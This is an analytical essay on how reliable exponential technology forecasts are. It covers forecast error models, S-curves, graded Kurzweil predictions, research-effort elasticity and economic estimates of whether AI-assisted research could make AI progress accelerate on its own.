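Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

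y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + noise

In a random walk, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ, which is negative when costs fall, plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, σ, is the technology's volatility. Shocks accumulate because the cost starts each year from wherever the previous year left it. When forecasters instead fit a straight line, which is more common, they expect the cost to return to the line after a bad year.

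To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. Their forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a shock with variance σ², which adds up to τσ². The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of σ²/m. Because the same mistake in μ repeats every year, it is multiplied by τ, and its variance by τ². Together these give

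variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term exceeds the first when the forecast covers more years than the record. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 15 with 20 yearly changes in the record and 30 with five.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are not independent and a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Adding one number for this correlation, the same for every technology, made the formula fit the data at nearly all horizons. Because they chose that number to match the errors, the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance, though a single number could easily have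 failed to fit 20 horizons at once.

The choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose which to drop using the full records, which a forecaster at the start would not have had.

### A ten-year forecast from a one-year doubling time

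Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster assumes computing per dollar doubles every year and concludes that a dollar will buy 1,024 times as much computing at the end of 2036. Farmer and Lafond give no volatility for computing per dollar, so the calculation below uses their figure for hard disks, 0.32. Hard-disk costs halved about every 14 months, which is closer to one year than for any other hardware in their data. The calculation also assumes that shocks follow a bell curve and that the forecaster knows the volatility exactly.

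With 20 yearly changes and independent shocks, the standard deviation of the error is 0.32 × √15, or 1.24 on the natural log scale. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 1.8 doublings. The 95% range is 6.5 to 13.5 doublings, so a dollar in 2036 would buy between 90 and 11,600 times as much as in 2026.

The table turns this into dates. It lists the period during which a 1,024-fold improvement lies inside the 95% range.

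| Yearly changes in the record | Shocks | Wait in years | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Independent | 7.2 to 14.5 | 2034 to 2041 |
| 20 | Correlated, as in the tests | 6.5 to 16.8 | 2033 to 2043 |
| 5 | Independent | 6.5 to 18.4 | 2033 to 2045 |
| 5 | Correlated, as in the tests | 5.9 to 24.0 | 2032 to 2050 |

Every range extends further on the late side than the early side because forecasts become less certain further into the future. The ranges may also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, and their two fitted curves give a volatility of 0.39 or 0.55 for a technology that doubles every year.

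Even when the trend is estimated from 20 yearly changes and the shocks are independent, the 95% range for an 18-year forecast extends a factor of about 40 in either direction. The 20-fold shortfall in Kurzweil's computing formula between 2005 and 2023 is therefore an ordinary error for a forecast that long, and doesn't show that exponential forecasting fails. But with errors of that size, the method can't be used to predict the year in which $1,000 will buy the capacity of a brain.

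### Eight centuries of small arms

The random-walk model assumes one average rate of improvement, while Kurzweil's full law requires the rate to rise. Telling the two apart takes a long record and a choice of curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and reported that no method is generally accepted as the best. The success of an extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve.

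Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, tested five curves on an unusually long record of more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily. A longbow of 1180 could shoot five arrows a minute, while a hand-held gun of 1350 fired one shot every two minutes. Kott and colleagues therefore built a combined score by multiplying the projectile's speed and mass by the weapon's range and rate of fire, each raised to a power. They chose the powers that brought the scores closest to the curve they were testing.

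In the table, a higher R² means a closer fit. A lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is better; it falls as the fit gets closer and rises with extra constants. The last column gives the average error of forecasts made with only the weapons known in 1800 or 1900.

| Growth curve | R² | BIC | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Exponential with a steadily rising growth rate | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
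| Exponential with a growth rate rising as the square of time | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential, after Kurzweil | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Two simple exponentials, with a break in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

The two simple exponentials fitted the data best, but Kott and colleagues preferred the curve with a steadily rising growth rate, which made the best forecasts with few constants. On that curve, the score's doubling time fell from 61 years in 1500 to 23 years in 2000. The curve happens to have the same shape as the one Kurzweil derived in 2001 through mistaken algebra. Kurzweil's double exponential made forecasts that were almost as good.

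The best fit came from a single jump in the 1830s, around the time gunsmiths introduced the percussion cap and a new type of bullet. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that progress accelerates in a field far from computing. Nordhaus's computing data also fitted jumps better than smooth acceleration. The curve with a break probably forecast poorly because nobody in 1800 could have known a jump was coming.

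The larger problem is overfitting, which happens when a model is flexible enough to match chance patterns in its data. Most researchers choose a measure of performance first and then look for a trend. Kott and colleagues fitted the measure and the trend together, so some of the regularity comes from the method. Each curve also uses its own exponents to calculate the score, which makes the R² values hard to compare. Under the simple exponential, rate of fire hardly counted, and Kott and colleagues rejected that curve partly because soldiers plainly care about rate of fire. In the score they preferred, doubling a weapon's range multiplies its value about fivefold, while doubling its rate of fire adds only 31%. These weights came from the fitting process rather than from soldiers. Kott and colleagues caution that a weapon with a higher score is not necessarily better.

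The forecasts from 1800 and 1900 use only the weapons known at the time, which gives some protection against overfitting. But they cover only two starting dates in one history, while the study of 53 technologies includes thousands of forecasts.

### The S-curve objection

Accelerating and steady curves share one assumption, that growth will not soon level off. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, rejects it. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains. The simplest such curve is

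X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as M × e^(α(t − t₀)), a simple exponential.

The ceiling M is therefore nearly impossible to detect from early data. A technology at 0.1% of its ceiling has ten doublings left, and one at 10% has just over three, but both have so far followed nearly the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. Modis calculates that the exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. He considers a gap of that size unmistakable, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for noise in technology data, since hard-disk costs typically strayed from their trend by about a third in a single year. The exponential is twice as high as the S-curve only at the midpoint, when one doubling remains.

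US oil production is Modis's clearest example. An exponential fitted the total amount produced from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. The two curves then diverged, and the exponential forecast later production poorly despite having fitted the previous 92 years of data.

People who forecast with S-curves also have trouble predicting where growth will level off. In 2012 Modis expected the share of people using the internet outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he thought it would eventually rise again. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about two thirds of the world's population was online by 2023, which puts the share outside those two regions at well over half.

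Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve but replies that a new paradigm then takes over. His description of the past is not controversial. *The real cost of sequencing*, a study of the cost of reading DNA, also describes computing's long exponential trends as several S-curves added together. Modis objects that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil thinks that will happen too late to matter.

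Successful technologies alone cannot show how reliably a new method arrives before the old one runs out, because charts of long-lived trends leave out the technologies that stalled. A fair test would start with all the technologies that were improving at some past date and count how often a successor arrived in time. It would also compare growth rates before and after each change of method. A falling rate would favour Modis, a constant rate a simple exponential, and a rising rate Kurzweil's full law. Computing since 2005 is a partial test. Successors to the CPU arrived, but the doubling time did not shrink.

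Another test of Kurzweil's argument is whether he could name the next computing paradigm in advance. In 1999 he predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of computing circuit by 2019, but chipmakers were still using silicon that year. This failure shows that the argument is of little use for identifying the next paradigm, though it does not disprove the argument, which requires only that some successor arrive.

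### Grading Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil's published predictions show more directly how well he forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many short predictions about 2009, 2019 and later years. He graded the 147 predictions for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counting 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

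In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, also graded them.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. According to the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer received 105 statements in random order. Thirty-four people returned grades, and 24 graded every statement. The 2019 percentages below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

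| Who graded | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil scored his own predictions at least twice as high as anyone else did. It is not unusual for futurists to score themselves highly. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports that he graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 88% correct or essentially correct.

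Armstrong calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The evidence for the poor self-assessment is stronger than the evidence for acceptable forecasting. Armstrong considers even 30% accuracy far better than chance for such specific statements, but nobody has worked out what chance would be, or asked another forecaster in 1999 to predict the same things. Some statements were also much easier than others. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the credit even though the interesting part of his prediction had failed.

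Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If computers improve more slowly than expected, a dozen statements about small, cheap or wearable computers can fail together, so the 172 statements provide far fewer than 172 independent pieces of evidence. The lower score for 2019 fits the rule that errors grow with the length of the forecast, but the two scores are only roughly comparable because the statements and most of the graders were different.

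The grades provide little evidence about doubling times, because most of the statements describe what people would buy and do. The 2019 graders who gave a verdict all agreed that five predictions were false, and all five concerned lifelike virtual presence and touch. The trend in computing per dollar can help estimate when a headset will be affordable, but not whether people will want to wear it. The statement the graders rated most accurate, that a human underclass would still be an issue, did not depend on computing. A prediction can also come true for reasons outside the trend, as happened with Watson.

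Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen but too early. If he is ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should look accurate in 2029, and if change takes twice as long as he expects, they should look accurate in 2039. But a higher score in those years would only weakly support this view, because many of the predictions will stay true once they come true, and almost any forecaster's score would rise with time.

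## Whether progress feeds on itself

A steady trend does not reveal its own cause, so Kurzweil's explanation, that better technology speeds up its own improvement, needs a separate test. The strength of this feedback comes down to one number, the exponent a in

dW/dt = kW^a

where W is accumulated knowledge, t is time and k is a constant. If knowledge increases by 1%, the speed at which people add to it increases by about a%. Economists call such a number an elasticity.

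### How much depends on the exponent

Suppose W starts at 1 and k is ln 2, so that W doubles every year when a is 1. For any other a, the solution is

W = [1 + (1 − a)kt]^(1/(1 − a))

| a | W after 5 years | W after 10 years | W after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 194 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 1.1 | 70 | 135,000 | Infinite after 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 2.9 years | | |

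Changing a from 1 to 0.9 reduces the improvement over ten years from a thousandfold to 194-fold, while changing it to 1.1 raises the improvement to 135,000-fold. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before, so doublings get 7% longer each time when a is 0.9 and 7% shorter when a is 1.1. With a at 1.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. These cases are hard to tell apart from early data, since after two years W is 3.7 when a is 0.9 and 4.4 when a is 1.1.

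In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil considers only exponents of 1 and above. He explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he uses the word "singularity" as a comparison with the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. This use does not require knowledge to become infinite.

The writer Ramez Naam has argued for weaker feedback. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure is too low, because it assumes that a team of intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, when it has already built one of intelligence 2. If the team's effort was enough for 2, twice the effort is enough for 2 × √2, or about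 2.8. Given equal time, the next two generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach 4. Naam's conclusion still holds after the correction, since each generation improves on the last by a smaller amount.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to deliver it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. They thought that running existing programs faster would not be enough, and that scientists would have to understand human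 cognition before they could write better ones.

They also argued that a "complexity brake" would keep that understanding from coming at an exponential pace. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. In the equation's terms, they were claiming that a is below 1 in neuroscience.

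*Technology Review* published Kurzweil's reply, "Kurzweil Responds: Don't Underestimate the Singularity" (2011), a week later. Kurzweil complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and apparently had not read the 2005 book. He argued that software also improves exponentially, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms doubled in efficiency roughly every year. He also disputed the complexity brake, arguing that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes of design information once compressed, so the brain's basic plan cannot be as complicated as its wiring looks.

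Kurzweil used Watson as an example of what machines could already do. He conceded that its grasp of language was not quite human. "If it were, we would be at the Turing test level now," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in *AI systems will prove useful long before they become self aware* (2014). Watson still beat the best players, and he attributed this to the speed and reliability of computer memory.

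That concession makes Watson weak evidence against Allen and Greaves, who had not denied that a fast machine with a good memory could win a quiz. Language models, which can handle requests their developers never planned for, are much better evidence for Kurzweil's view that software would keep improving.

Allen and Greaves were right that faster chips would not be enough, since developers also had to find the Transformer and learn to balance model size against training data. They were wrong that a science of cognition had to come first, because developers trained networks to predict text without any agreed theory of how people think. That approach is closest to building an equivalent of human cognition from scratch. Lincoln Cannon, a technologist who answered them the day after their article appeared, was closer to right on this point. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*,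 Cannon (2011) argues that people can model systems they do not understand, although he was thinking of models based on brain scans rather than the text that led to the breakthrough.

Kurzweil made part of the same mistake, because he too expected brain research to supply much of the method. In his 2005 appendix, he calls knowledge of human intelligence "a primary source of the software of intelligence". The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but AI developers largely made progress without relying on brain research.

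### The research effort behind Moore's law

The best evidence on the exponent comes from Kurzweil's own field. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the pace of progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. They found that doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The doubling time of about two years therefore stayed steady only because chipmakers kept hiring more researchers. In Bloom and colleagues' data for chips, density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times, or about once every ten years. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, these rates imply an exponent a of about 0.8. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, a is closer to 1 but still below it.

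If chipmakers had kept the same number of researchers throughout, then with an exponent of 0.8, density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about three million-fold. By then it would have been doubling only every eight years. The line on the chart is straight because growing research effort happened to offset weakening returns.

Kurzweil's model does include growing resources, as N. But in his equations a is 1, so the growth rate rises in proportion to resources, and an 18-fold increase in effort should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The extra effort only kept the doubling time from lengthening, so the result was a simple exponential rather than the double exponential his model predicts. Such a trend continues only as long as companies find it worthwhile to pay for ever more research.

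Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Commenting on a version of the study that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, it questions why constant effort should produce exponential growth. After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density. With 25 times as many researchers, each would add over a million times as much as in 1970 in absolute terms.

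Both descriptions are correct, and an exponent between 0 and 1 explains why. Existing knowledge helps researchers add more transistors each year, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. Kurzweil is right that progress in chips feeds on itself, but the feedback is too weak to sustain even a fixed doubling time without more researchers.

### When AI does the research

An AI system that can do research adds a feedback loop that chip design never fully had. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which in its usual form is

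dA/dt = θA^(1 − β) I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much adding effort helps. When effort is fixed, the exponent a is 1 − β, which is below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort I grows in proportion to A. The exponent becomes 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ > β. This means progress speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency.

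Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for the research group Forethought in 2025 that ideas may keep getting harder to find, but a growing AI workforce could more than offset the difficulty without any new chips. Their argument depends on the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once. The ratio for chips is about five, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues. If computers had done all the work of designing chips, and their research output had risen in step with chip density, progress would have accelerated enormously. It did not, because design tools helped engineers without replacing them.

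Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ratio for AI software is about 1, which is the boundary value. They assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so widely that the true ratio could easily be above or below 1.

### Reports from AI companies

AI companies now use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. By Anthropic's count, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since a model can write a great deal of code for an idea that fails.

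In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure. It reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a reason for caution. The company also reported no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work.

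OpenAI's spending shows a similar rise in use. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after July, and Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who spend this much presumably find the agents useful, but spending could rise tenfold without the research going ten times as fast.

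The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible, gives a better view of results. The technology news site The Decoder reports on a study of the contest by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. People made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time.

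AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the speedrun. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026, which was a hard test because contestants had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that works on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches can clear them very quickly and then add little, however many copies a company runs.

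### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues combine this kind of evidence into a single condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computing stay constant. They multiply three links:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

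They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the common scale for AI tests described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Making training about 15% more efficient raises a model's score on that index by roughly one point. With the first link at 1, 15% more research effort makes training 15% more efficient. A one-point improvement therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce another. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

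The paper estimates the actual figure from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported becoming four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

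At 9%, each point of improvement leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 of another, and so on. The series adds up to about 2.3 points, so the feedback more than doubles the effect of an outside improvement and then dies out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that has to exceed 1 for improvements to amplify themselves. Rapid progress can occur below that threshold, and a system can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration.

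The gap between the estimated gain of 9% a point and the 15% threshold is uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point. The fourfold figure also covers only human tasks, while research needs computing as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by a factor of 1.6, or 3% a point, which is below even the 7% threshold.

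The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point is rising. If the last four of the 16 points had doubled productivity, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence does not show that AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration, but it is too poor to show how far away that is.

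### Limits on the feedback

An exponent above 1 might not stay above 1. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computation, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would look like the start of an explosion until the unimproved process limited further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

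The computing needed for experiments could also hold progress back. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips, so they might have more ideas but be unable to test more of them. Attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive.

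The Transformer's growing advantage at large scale suggests another limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training computation and min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that they add nothing until someone buys more computing. The authors also give a reason to doubt that AI is like this. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing, and with fixed budgets they might have looked for different ones.

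More computing power would ease several of these limits, and better AI can help pay for it. This resembles Kurzweil's economic feedback loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Attributing all AI progress to software would leave out this loop, which may currently be stronger than the software one.

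The loop depends, however, on what outside investors expect AI to earn later, because they, more than customers, pay for AI companies' research. It also depends on having places to put the chips, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
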